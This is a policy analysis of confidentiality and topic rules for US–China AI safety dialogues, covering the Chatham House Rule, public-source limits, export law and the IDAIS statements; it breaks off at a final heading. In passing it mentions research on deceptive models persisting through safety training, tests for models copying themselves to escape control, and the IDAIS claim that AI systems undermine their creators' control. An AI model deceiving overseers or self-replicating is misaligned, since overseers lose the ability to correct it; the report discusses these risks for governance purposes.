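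Guest and colleagues also think the rule may help good proposals avoid controversy over where they came from. A Cold War experiment suggests how large this effect could be. In the 1980s, the psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90 percent thought it would favor the United States or treat both sides evenly. The figure was 80 percent when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44 percent when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

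An anonymous proposal from an AI dialogue might get a similarly fair hearing. But the Rule does not mention nationality, so a participant could arguably follow it and still report that the Chinese side suggested a hotline for AI accidents. That report would give skeptics in Washington the fact most likely to turn them against the idea.

### Does secrecy change what people say?

Research on the Chatham House Rule itself is thin. No published experiment seems to compare similar meetings with and without it, and nobody appears to have tested it in AI safety dialogues. Most of the support for the rule comes from people who run meetings. For example, Guest and colleagues note that the organizing committee of the Pugwash Conferences regarded confidentiality as essential to the conferences' effectiveness. Organizers have seen many more meetings than their critics, but they rarely see how the same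 people would have talked in public.

The closest evidence comes from economists who study committees. In *Committee Decision-Making under the Threat of Leaks*, Fehrler and Hahn (2020) modeled an advisory committee mathematically and tested the model in a laboratory. Three experts advise on a project that might harm everyone, or might help one group more than it hurts another. Each expert has some chance of learning what the project would do. They can share or withhold what they know, but can't lie about it, and they then vote on a recommendation. Two decision-makers, one from each group that might lose, can each block the project.

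Fehrler and Hahn compared a fully secret committee with a transparent one and with a secret one whose members could leak. As their model predicted, the experts shared the most information under full secrecy, and the groups as a whole did best. Openness hurt because a decision-maker who learned that his own group would lose from the project had a strong reason to veto it, even if its total benefits exceeded its costs.

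This result supports closed meetings better than it supports the Chatham House Rule. In the model, the damage comes from information reaching the decision-makers, whoever passes it on, and the Rule allows participants to pass it on. A participant who fears how officials will react to a fact, rather than to her for mentioning it, gains little from anonymity and would need the meeting to be off the record. The laboratory subjects also faced none of the legal and career risks of a real dialogue.

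Fehrler and Hahn also summarize two studies of real officials, the members of the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. Meade and Stasavage (2008) and Hansen and colleagues (2018) compared transcripts from before and after the decision to publish records of the committee's meetings. Once members knew that outsiders would read their words, debates became more scripted and members became more reluctant to oppose the chairman. Hansen's team also found that members seemed to prepare more carefully, and the team's measure of influence suggested that this benefit outweighed the loss of dissent.

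The published transcripts contain both the remarks and the speakers' names. The Federal Reserve studies therefore can't show how candid members would have been if the committee had published the remarks without the names, which is closer to what the Chatham House Rule allows.

### Where the protection stops

The Rule is a convention, and its sanctions are mild. Chatham House can expel a member who breaks it or refuse to invite a visitor again, but it accepts no responsibility for breaches at events that others host. In 2001, Chatham House acknowledged that some organizations using the Rule have no sanctions at all, in which case the Rule works only if people see it as morally binding. The organizer of an AI dialogue can stop inviting someone who breaks the Rule, but this matters a good deal only to people who want to stay in this small field.

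Misunderstandings are probably a more common danger than deliberate breaches. Chatham House advises hosts to record in writing whether the Rule applies and to read it out or send it to participants in advance. A US–China dialogue also needs an agreed Chinese text, since Chatham House treats only the English wording as definitive. Interpreters and note-takers also hear everything, so the organizer should make clear that the Rule covers them.

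The Rule does not create a legal privilege like the one that protects a client's conversations with a lawyer. If an American court or congressional committee orders a participant to testify about a meeting, she cannot refuse by citing the Rule. A signed confidentiality agreement would make a careless breach more expensive, but it would not normally excuse her from testifying. Chinese participants cannot use the Rule to avoid questions from state security investigators.

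Governments have not promised to follow the Rule, and it does not stop an intelligence service from listening in. It also does not release participants from a duty to report to an employer or ministry. A participant can often meet that duty without breaking the Rule by describing the discussion and leaving out the names. But if a superior asks who said what, he must break his promise or risk his job, and the people he names may never find out. Organizers can't prevent this, but they can ask participants at the start what they will have to report, so that everyone can decide how much to say.

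A participant who names no one can still expose a colleague by accident. One of the eight Americans on the National Committee's 2025 list worked for an insurance company. If an article reported that an American at the meeting wanted insurers to set safety standards for AI developers, many readers would guess that the idea came from that delegate. They could be wrong, but if the delegate denied it, suspicion would fall on the other seven.

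The guidance against identifying speakers implicitly covers this case, so a careful participant would leave out the speaker's nationality and profession, and perhaps wait a few weeks before using the remark. But such details often make a remark worth repeating. An official will pay more attention to a warning about a Chinese company's safety tests if he knows it came from someone who works there.

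### Hiding names from the public but not from governments

Governments can learn who attended from visa applications, travel approvals and the participants themselves. Guest and colleagues do not think organizers could or should hide attendance from governments, but they still see a reason to hide it from the public. An official may already know that a professor went to a dialogue and welcome her advice. If newspapers then attack her for going, meeting her becomes a political risk for him too. The Johnson administration avoided Pugwash for the same reason.

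Secrecy about attendance can also stop one controversial guest from discrediting everyone else at the meeting, or the subjects they discussed.

Withholding names probably helps Americans more than Chinese participants, because a hostile congressman or reporter needs a name to attack. Chinese participants have more to fear from their employers and the state, which may have approved their trips and so already know they attended. An unpublished participant list could still spare them nationalist criticism online.

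Participants whose names are kept private lose the credit they might have gained for working on AI safety. Guest and colleagues think this could make some people less willing to attend and leave those who do with less influence afterward. A summary of the meeting will also attract less attention if nobody knows whose views it contains. Organizers can describe the participants in general terms, such as "senior scientists from both countries," but this will attract less attention than a list of famous scientists would.

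Guest and colleagues therefore suggest organizers publish only the names of participants who would gain more than they lose from being named, and say that the list is incomplete. A well-known professor with a secure job could be named to lend the meeting authority, while a junior researcher from a Chinese company stays off the list. But if a list names every American and no Chinese participants, some readers will assume the Chinese side has something to hide. Anyone who signs a published statement also gives up their anonymity.

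### The cost in accountability

Suppose an AI company's employee assures foreign colleagues that his company would delay releasing an unsafe model. If the company releases it anyway, those who heard the promise can't publicly say who made it. Outside experts also can't correct technical mistakes they never hear about, or notice that a proposal came from someone who would profit from it.

Guest and colleagues accept that such losses of accountability can do significant harm, but they expect the benefits to outweigh that harm in a dialogue among private experts.

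Dutton (2018) argues in *The Chatham House Rule Should be the Exception* that the Rule should be kept for exceptional cases, not used routinely. He notes that one of its main purposes was to increase transparency by freeing officials to speak. Chatham House itself applies the Rule to only a small proportion of its meetings. American and Chinese experts on military AI have a better case for using the Rule than delegates at an ordinary industry conference, but they could still hold part of the meeting on the record, such as presentations of published research.

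The organizers of the 1975 Asilomar Conference chose more openness. About 150 molecular biologists met in California to discuss whether and how to resume recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genetic material from different organisms. They had voluntarily stopped some of this work because they feared it might create dangerous bacteria or viruses.

The organizers of the Asilomar conference invited sixteen journalists, who agreed not to file stories until it ended, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). The journalists could record the sessions to prepare their articles, but not broadcast the tapes. The organizers also made recordings for an archive and let any speaker ask for a pause in the taping, but nobody did. This doesn't prove that the speakers felt at ease, because asking for a pause in front of sixteen journalists would have drawn attention to whatever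 the speaker said next.

As a result, the public could learn who argued for what. Michael Rogers of Rolling Stone reported that James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, called for an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer, an organizer, immediately asked what had changed in the six months since Watson helped launch it. Under the Chatham House Rule, Rogers could have reported that someone wanted to end the moratorium, but not that one of the people who launched it had changed his mind.

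Katja Grace reports in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) that Paul Berg, the main organizer, thought the journalists helped the conference succeed by keeping it from looking like "a secretive meeting of scientists" whose conclusions everyone else had to accept. But their presence could not satisfy people who wanted a say in the decision. During the conference, the activist group Science for the People circulated an open letter demanding public participation, which the scientists did not formally discuss. Disputes over the research continued in town meetings, Congress and the courts for about five years.

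It is also unclear how freely the scientists spoke. Grace cites Henry Bourne, who relied on accounts from Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, two pioneers of the technique, and claimed that participants were too afraid to speak their minds or vote as they believed. Bourne criticized the unpleasant atmosphere and the organizers rather than the press, so his account is little evidence that the journalists silenced anyone.

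Guest and colleagues reply that the legitimacy Berg wanted usually matters less than the benefits of confidentiality, though they would consider admitting journalists if a dialogue especially needed broad public acceptance. The differences between Asilomar and a private US–China dialogue support their view. The scientists at Asilomar proposed rules for their own laboratories, and the US National Institutes of Health later adopted those rules, so the public had a strong claim to know how the scientists reached them. A private US–China dialogue has no such authority, and its participants are more likely to be accused of helping a rival. The public's claim would be stronger if governments began to adopt what the participants recommend.

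Organizers could also release a full record years later, when naming speakers might do less harm. But a delay may not be enough to keep participants candid. Federal Reserve officials became more guarded even though the Fed waits about five years to publish its transcripts.

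## What can be discussed if only public information is allowed?

Others can use a technical idea they hear even if the speaker's name is kept secret, so organizers also need rules about content. Under the strictest rule, a public-source limit, participants discuss only published information.

In a May 2024 brief for IAPS, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams looked for subjects that participants could discuss to help reduce AI risks while avoiding two dangers.

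### The two dangers

The first danger, which IAPS calls proliferation, is spreading knowledge of how to build AI systems with greater offensive or "dual-use" capabilities. Dual-use capabilities can serve both harmful and beneficial ends. The ability to write complex software is one example, because the software could be used for a cyberattack.

Even safety research can spread this knowledge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. This makes the model less likely to behave dangerously, but also more useful to whoever owns it, including an army. A rival that learned such techniques could catch up with the leading developers, and a closer race might tempt everyone to cut corners on safety. More developers could also then build a powerful system, and one of them might be careless.

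The second danger is unintended capabilities disclosure. To build trust, a scientist might deliberately reveal what her country's AI systems can do, against her government's wishes. She might also do it by accident, for example while explaining which research her company is paying for. If a government learned that its rival had excellent AI for cyber defense, it could invest in more sophisticated attacks or compete in some other way.

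IAPS is less sure that disclosure would make the race itself more dangerous. It cites one mathematical model in which more information about rivals increases the danger, and another in which this happens only if a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning. Governments also sometimes reveal capabilities on purpose, as in arms control, but a Track II participant has no authority to make that choice for them.

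### Seven groups of safer topics

IAPS sorts its suggestions into seven groups. It considers the first five safer mainly because participants can discuss them without unpublished technical details.

One group of topics covers how AI developers govern themselves. Participants can compare their experiences of outside audits, pre-release tests for dangerous abilities, and "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave. Explaining why an auditor should be independent reveals little about the model. Some good practices, such as protection against spies, would even slow proliferation if more developers adopted them.

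Participants can also compare national regulation, since the laws are public. They might discuss whether one regulator works better than several, or which risks a country can handle alone. A third topic is international governance, including which risks need joint action, what institutions could help, and which red lines no developer should cross. Participants can discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible model without describing anyone's AI systems.

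The fourth group concerns preventing dangerous AI from spreading to other countries, for example through norms about which research to publish. IAPS expects such talks to reduce proliferation overall, even if the United States and China learn a little from each other. Participants should avoid discussing measures that become easier to evade once people know the details, such as a company's protections for its model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned). IAPS takes no position on whether to discuss American chip controls on China.

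The fifth group of topics is the risks themselves. For example, participants could discuss a published experiment in which deceptive language models remained deceptive after standard safety training, and what this means for testing. Rivals can already read the paper, so discussing it adds little danger.

Even when speakers share only public information, listeners can draw conclusions from what they emphasize. If the Americans spend most of their time on cyberattacks, Chinese participants might infer that American laboratories have seen a jump in their models' hacking ability. News that a developer has started testing for a particular danger could give a similar impression. Such inferences could affect policy even if they are wrong. Organizers can reduce this problem by agreeing on the agenda in advance, so that a speaker's choice of topic reveals less.

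IAPS relaxes the public-source limit in the last two groups. The sixth covers technical safety methods that do little to make models more capable. Multi-agent safety aims to prevent harm when several AI systems interact, as trading algorithms did in the "flash crash" of 2010, rather than to make any one system more powerful. Power aversion would discourage a model from seeking money or influence it does not need, which might make it less capable at some tasks. Anomaly detection warns people when a system behaves strangely. Any of these methods could still reveal something about the system it was designed for.

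IAPS is more cautious about sharing filters against misuse because the two countries disagree about what counts as misuse. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold core socialist values, so an American filter could help censors.

The seventh group covers testing models for dangerous abilities. Participants can safely discuss how much access auditors should have and how to keep them independent. When it comes to technical details, IAPS distinguishes offensive abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, from evasive ones, such as a model copying itself to a server its developer does not control. Testers often try to bring out an ability as strongly as possible, so a good test for an offensive ability can teach a rival how to produce it. IAPS thinks an AI that escapes human control would be harder for a rival to turn into a weapon, so it would let participants share technical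 insights, including unpublished insights, about tests for evasion.

This distinction looks weaker now than it did in 2024. IAPS already acknowledged that tests of self-copying might help people build better AI agents. An AI that can break into a server to copy itself can also break in to steal data. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). With models this good at hacking, organizers would struggle to keep tests for escape separate from tests for cyberattack.

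*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) also describes evaluations as one of the harder areas for cooperation, though it does not advise against it. It sees fewer problems with shared protocols, which mostly record what both sides already know. It also favors research on verification, such as ways to confirm how much computing power a developer used. This still carries some risk, because inspectors could learn about a data center's security while checking.

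Some safety techniques would prevent accidents but also make a rival's models more useful. IAPS deliberately leaves open how much safety benefit participants should give up to avoid its two dangers. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests as a rough answer that he would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Nobody can measure safety and capability this precisely, so his rule helps only in clear cases. Where people draw the line will also depend on whether they fear an accident in a Chinese laboratory more than a Chinese lead in AI.

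### What American law counts as published

Limiting a dialogue to public sources has legal value because American export controls exempt published technology. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, treats unclassified technology or software as published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Putting it in a public library or on an open website is enough. A researcher can also send an unpublished paper to a journal's editors, or to the organizers of an open conference, if she intends it to become public once they accept it.

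Information shared at a meeting can also count as published, but only if its distribution is unlimited and the meeting is "generally accessible to the interested public". Most dialogues would fail this test because the organizers choose a small group of attendees.

An invitation-only event can sometimes count as open. The Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, an older set of answers from the Commerce Department, describes a scientific conference where researchers could apply to attend and the organizers invited the leading ones. Participants could take notes but not record the talks. The department considered this conference open and said that holding it abroad would make no difference. It would not have been open if the organizers had banned notes. The department revised the rule in 2016, so these answers are a better guide to its past reasoning than to how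 it would decide a case today.

Sharing an unpublished technical fact in a closed dialogue does not publish it. The confidentiality that protects participants politically can even weaken their legal position, since keeping a meeting off the record, in Chatham House's sense, restricts further dissemination. The Chatham House Rule is less of a problem because participants may use what they hear, but the public still cannot attend.

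Some unpublished technical work can be shared without an export licence, because the rules don't cover results from fundamental research, which researchers are free to publish. In one of the Commerce Department's examples, a university researcher wants to tell a visiting Chinese scientist about her unpublished work on advanced materials. The department says she probably needs no licence if no contract restricts the release of her research, but she should assume someone will later question her visitor about anything of military value.

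Company researchers have less freedom. If an employer can hold back results as trade secrets, sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague may require a licence. Once the company has cleared the results for publication without restriction or delay, its researchers can share them before the paper appears.

A company that wants to discuss a finding at a dialogue could therefore clear it for publication or post it online beforehand. This would work for a general lesson about testing, but not for a weakness that hackers could exploit.

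### Is public information safe under Chinese law?

Chinese participants have no equally clear definition. The closest may be the Supreme People's Court's 2001 interpretation of the crime of supplying intelligence to foreigners. It defines intelligence as matters related to national security or interests that are not yet public, or that should not be public under official rules. Discussing a published regulation should be safe under this definition, but discussing a leaked document might not be, even if anyone can find it online.

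Compiling public information can also create risk. China's secrecy law covers data that become secret when combined, and this could apply even if every item came from a public procurement notice. The US government can classify a compilation of unclassified facts too, but this mainly affects officials and other people with access to classified information.

Two cases suggest that Chinese officials may object to what someone learns from public material, though neither involved an AI safety dialogue. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over the purchase of a database about Chinese oil wells. His defenders said that the database had been commercially available and that officials classified it only after the sale. In 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing had restricted foreign access to Chinese databases, partly because American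 think tanks had used public records to write about sensitive subjects.

Commenting on public material is probably safer than compiling it, unless the speaker has inside knowledge. A Chinese professor can explain a published AI regulation, but if she helped write it and mentions which ministry objected, she might reveal a work secret. Organizers could send participants a reading list in advance so they can ask their employers to approve it, although an employer's approval would not bind the security authorities.

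### An illustrative session on cyber misuse

Suppose an organizer holds a closed session in Singapore on testing whether AI models can help hackers. The session follows the Chatham House Rule, and participants may discuss only information from public sources. An American from an AI company and a Chinese researcher from a state-backed laboratory attend, and both have run such tests. Real participants would need legal advice about their own circumstances.

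| Information | Could the American discuss it? | Could the Chinese researcher discuss it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published test score | Yes | Yes, without adding inside knowledge |
| Published test method | Yes, as described in the paper | Yes, as described in the paper |
| Unpublished failure rate | No, unless her company publishes it first | No, unless the laboratory publishes it first |
| Unpublished safeguard weakness | No, but she could report it to the developer | No, and the law may forbid it |

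If a published evaluation reports that a model solved 60 of 100 hacking exercises, participants can ask whether the exercises resemble real attacks. But if someone asks whether a newer, unreleased model has done better, even a refusal to answer could suggest that it has, so the chair should rule out such questions for everyone.

The published paper describes the exercises and the tools the model could use. Participants can criticize the method or explain how they would interpret the results. But if the American participant explains how to get a higher score using a technique the paper does not mention, she is sharing unpublished information about an offensive ability. IAPS would keep this kind of advice out of a dialogue.

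The failure rate is more tempting to share. If the company's safeguards failed to block 8 percent of hacking requests in a private test, the American probably would not need an export licence to share that percentage alone, because people could learn almost nothing from it about how to build a model. She would still break the public-source limit, and probably her duty of confidentiality to her employer. The Chinese researcher's figure might be a work secret if he ran the test for a government agency, and officials could also decide that it relates to national security. The two could instead discuss how to measure failure rates and how high a rate should delay a release.

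The safeguard weakness is a particular wording that gets the model to write attack software. Describing it would give everyone in the room a way to misuse the model. American export rules control some technology for developing "intrusion software". They exempt sharing a vulnerability with people responsible for fixing it, but policy experts at a dialogue would not normally qualify. The American should report the weakness to the developer instead.

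Chinese rules in force since 2021 forbid disclosing unpublished security vulnerabilities in network products to foreigners other than the product's supplier. It is unclear whether the rules cover weaknesses in an AI model's safeguards, but few researchers would want to risk breaking them by discussing such a weakness at an international meeting.

Governments can also impose controls on a particular model at short notice. MacCarthy and Schonander report that in June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models. The government later lifted the restriction on one but kept it on the more capable Mythos 5. The order covered access to the models, not conversations about them, but an employee would still be wise to ask a lawyer before describing unpublished tests of a restricted model.

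### Choosing topics from public documents

Organizers can also use public documents to find subjects that interest both sides. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including government policies, company white papers and reports on new models.

Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways to govern AI. Two of them then separately judged whether the countries' views on each subject overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and discussed any disagreements. They did not calculate how often their judgments matched, so readers cannot tell how much the ratings depend on who made them.

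A comparison of US and Chinese documents showed strong overlap on two risks, unreliable systems and too little information for users. Both countries' documents also supported using AI to improve safety and bringing companies, academics and officials together to discuss policy. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model evaluations and outside audits, but weak on privacy, legal liability and the disclosure of information about AI systems.

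The moderate ratings don't reflect some important differences. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but classed this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the concern was whether a model would make a chemical or biological weapon easier to develop. Two experts could agree that models need testing for chemical risks and still have quite different tests in mind.

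Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments themselves handle dangerous capabilities and the tests for them. They suggest that Track II dialogues discuss newer ideas, such as registering powerful models or using AI to test other AI systems. Under this division, the technical part of the cyber session in Singapore would belong in official talks.

The study is already somewhat dated. Its documents come from April 2024, and executive-branch sources supplied 161 of the 189 American passages. Many of those passages came from Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In China, Shanghai AI Lab has since developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

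Siddiqui and colleagues also caution that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most useful. Two countries may agree about reliability because it is uncontroversial, while never discussing the disagreements that could cause a crisis. Their recommendations partly resemble those of IAPS, but the two sets are not independent, since Siddiqui and Guest each commented on the other's work. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which convenes IDAIS.

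### Describing safety work in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country works on safety because it serves its own interests, whatever the other does. When participants discuss the topics they have chosen, each side describes its own practice and learns from the other's. Neither makes its safety measures conditional on a concession from the other.

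An American might explain how companies test models for dangerous abilities, and a Chinese expert might explain how regulators require companies to register and test their models. Sheehan thinks the United States could, without adopting China's controls on speech, learn from how Chinese experts from companies, universities and government write technical standards together. He would leave talks if China offered more safety only in return for looser chip controls.

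Sheehan considers both official and unofficial (Track II) talks, and would leave the less sensitive subjects to Track II. If technical exchanges seem too risky, he suggests that participants discuss broader approaches to testing, which they could do using public documents. MacCarthy and Schonander want the official dialogue to follow the same approach. They would start with a short list of risks and regularly exchange information about testing and safeguards. Tsinghua CISS suggests organizing official talks around the categories in the International AI Safety Report: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Both countries took part in the report's interim edition, so neither would be accepting the other's framework.

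The parallel approach also gives participants some political protection, because they have no concessions to defend when they get home. But listeners cannot easily check what they hear. Sheehan replies that a good conversation often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. This is plausible, because someone who has run a difficult test can usually answer questions about what went wrong. A strict limit to public sources rules out many of those answers, and two experts who have read the same papers may sound equally well prepared. Organizers might get more from the approach by allowing participants, with their employers' agreement, to share some unpublished details about procedure, such as who in a company can delay a release.

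### What participants have to leave out

Published information is often old or incomplete. A company may find a problem in an unreleased model months before publishing anything about it, and may never disclose a failed safeguard or a near miss. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, and that data on non-public incidents may be crucial for estimating risks. IAPS also accepts that many of its suggested discussions would be more productive if participants could describe what they had seen in unreleased systems.

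For example, Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos publicly at first, but let selected organizations use it to strengthen their defenses. None of them was Chinese, and the company refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese experts at a dialogue that spring could have discussed what Anthropic had published, but they had no results of their own to compare with it. American participants could not have helped them much without sharing nonpublic information.

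The number of Chinese papers published each month on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI figures in a Jewish World Review column. This gives participants more public work to discuss, but researchers are still more likely to publish a method that works than an embarrassing failure.

No organizer appears to have published a rule that lets participants share confidential test results or incident reports. It is unclear whether anyone used unpublished information in the off-the-record talks that the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations held in 2025. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published much safer material, a glossary of AI terms, in August 2024. IAPS allows unpublished insights about tests for evasion, which a strict public-source limit would exclude, but it advises organizers and does not run a dialogue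 itself.

Governments can decide to share more than public information. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons, and both countries wanted to avoid an accident.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) proposes a standing channel through which the two governments would exchange information about AI incidents, notify each other of new ones and review them afterward. Officials could decide before each exchange what to release, which private participants cannot do on their own. But officials would still have to persuade companies to report failures to them, and explain why some of those reports should go to a rival.

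## Why agree on principles instead of exchanging data?

Participants who cannot exchange unpublished data can still agree on what governments and AI developers should do, and publish the result. IDAIS has ended each of its five meetings with a statement of this kind.

Participants can write a principle without secret information. In 2024, for example, IDAIS participants agreed that no AI system should copy itself without human approval. A professor can propose that rule without knowing anything about an unreleased model. She can also show the exact wording to her employer or a lawyer before she signs, which she cannot do with an answer she gives in conversation. If a critic later asks what she was doing at a meeting with foreign rivals, she can point to the text. Because the text is public, participants in later dialogues can discuss it even if they are limited to public sources.

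The drawback of agreeing only on principles is that neither side learns anything about the other's AI systems. Experts in Beijing may agree with American experts that AI models shouldn't help anyone build a weapon, but they won't learn from this whether an American model can.

### What a data exchange would require

To answer that question, the experts would need test results, access to the model, or reports of past incidents.

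Foreign experts would need more than a test score to judge whether a model can help design a pathogen. They would want to see the questions, the model's answers and the tricks testers used to get around its safeguards. Sharing that material could spread dangerous knowledge and reveal how capable the model is. The experts who received it also could not tell whether the other side had left out its worst results.

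Access to the model would solve that last problem, because the visitors could run their own tests. But if the company gave them the model's weights, it could never take them back. Access through the company's servers is safer, but visitors could still collect the model's answers and use them to train a cheaper model, a technique called distillation. In September 2026, KPBS reported that the Trump administration had recently accused Chinese companies of distilling leading American models and had threatened sanctions. An American developer that gave Chinese testers access through a private dialogue would have to justify that decision to the US government.

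Incident reports usually reveal less about how to build a model, but they can identify a victim, describe an unfixed security hole, or give a lawyer evidence against the company. If the company removes all of this, foreign readers may learn that something went wrong but not why.

IDAIS participants do want developers, auditors and governments to share this kind of information with one another. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from IDAIS's Venice meeting, recommends incident reporting and independent auditors with access to developers' staff, systems and records. According to a New York Times report reposted by Portside, the group also thinks governments should be able to communicate about risks without making companies or researchers share proprietary information with competitors. The Venice participants also called for research on verification methods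 that would let a government confirm a developer's safety claims while protecting its private information. Those methods would make exchanging data much less dangerous, but the participants were asking for money to develop them, which suggests they were still far from ready.

### The five IDAIS statements

The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* wrongly places it at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI Safety Summit the following month.

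CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by the Berkeley research center that helped organize the meeting, gives the full statement. The participants wanted governments to register powerful models, require independent audits, and make developers immediately shut down any system that crossed a "red line". They did not define the red lines or say how powerful a model had to be to require registration. They did specify that leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and that government agencies should fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. Most of the nineteen signatories were academics, and four worked at Chinese institutions.

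In Beijing in March 2024, participants filled in the red lines. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
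- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

A tester could check the first rule fairly directly by giving a model the chance to copy itself and watching what it does. The others depend on words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious". A regulator would have to decide, for example, whether an attack is autonomous if a person chooses the target and the AI does everything else.

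IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 24 signatories for Beijing. They include Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, the head of research at ByteDance, and the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of large models. The statement they signed repeats the call for developers to spend a third of their budgets on safety. Anyone can now ask Zhipu whether it does, though the statement doesn't oblige the company to answer.

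Six months later, in Venice, participants turned to enforcement. They proposed that a developer whose model exceeds a set level of capability should have to present a "safety case" before release, meaning a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. They also wanted early-warning thresholds, set below the red lines, so that regulators would notice a dangerous model before it crossed one. An international body would bring national safety authorities together and might eventually make market access conditional on following global standards.

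This statement is more detailed than the other two of the first three about who should do what, but it still contains no thresholds. Futurism called it "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they might come about, and noted that it was unclear whether the international bodies would belong to the United Nations. IDAIS lists 31 signatories, including Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie. The list may be incomplete, because it omits Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the meeting's conveners.

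The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with AI deception. The participants stated that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They recommended safety evaluations before release, monitoring afterward, and more research on systems that are safe by design. They also called for red lines again, adding that outsiders should be able to verify that developers respect them. This was an improvement on Beijing, because a rule against deception is of little use if only the developer's own staff can check it. The 32 listed signatories included a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (a research institute under the industry ministry), and, again, Bowman.

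The fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from April 17 to 19, 2026, was about people who use AI to attack others, rather than AI that escapes control. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), which has the statement in Chinese and English, participants expected non-state actors "with minimal capacity" to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Readers will be able to check this prediction by the spring of 2027, which is unusual for a consensus statement.

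The London recommendations are also more practical. Governments and developers would agree on levels of AI hacking ability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and would put the agreement in a "legal compact" instead of relying only on voluntary promises. Developers would verify the identity of people using the most capable hacking models, and give trusted defenders early access so they could fix security holes first. Leading AI countries would share warning signs of AI-enabled attacks. To prevent biological attacks, governments would require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would try to filter dangerous biology out of the training data.

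Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four original conveners, Yao, Bengio, Zhang and Russell, among the signatories.

Criminals and terrorists are a convenient subject for a statement by Americans and Chinese, because neither delegation has to criticize the other's government. This may partly explain why the London text could be so detailed. Participants avoided the harder subject of cyberattacks by the two governments.

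### How the statements get written

Organizers have published only an outline of the process. In Beijing, participants discussed risks and agreed on the text on the first day, then presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement by FAR.AI, the non-profit that then housed the Safe AI Forum. In Venice, scientists developed the statement in the first half of the meeting and presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state, in the second, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In London, participants drafted and signed their statement within three days.

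None of these accounts explains who writes the first draft, how participants settle disputes over wording, or whether anyone has refused to sign. Two dozen people would struggle to write a detailed text from scratch in one day, so organizers probably arrive with a draft or at least a list of proposals.

Some signatories may have had little to do with the drafting. Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland, signed the Venice statement but joined the meeting on its second day, after the discussions on which the scientists based it. Hinton joined the Venice signatories remotely. Including such names makes the list longer and more impressive, but it means a signature shows only that someone accepted the text.

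Participants can have a statement checked before they sign it, but the timetable also weakens this advantage. A professor at a Chinese state university cannot easily get an answer from the university's administrators overnight. Organizers could send a draft weeks in advance, but participants who had cleared one version would then be reluctant to change it, and the meeting would become less of a discussion.

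Guest and colleagues recommended a looser approach. They wanted facilitators to encourage participants to search for the truth together rather than negotiate, and suggested publishing only a readout. They expected most of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own organizations afterward. Fynn Heide, one of the guide's three authors, now runs the Safe AI Forum, which goes further than the guide by publishing signed statements. IDAIS may have found that a joint statement by famous scientists attracts much more attention than a summary would.

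### The National Committee's agreement

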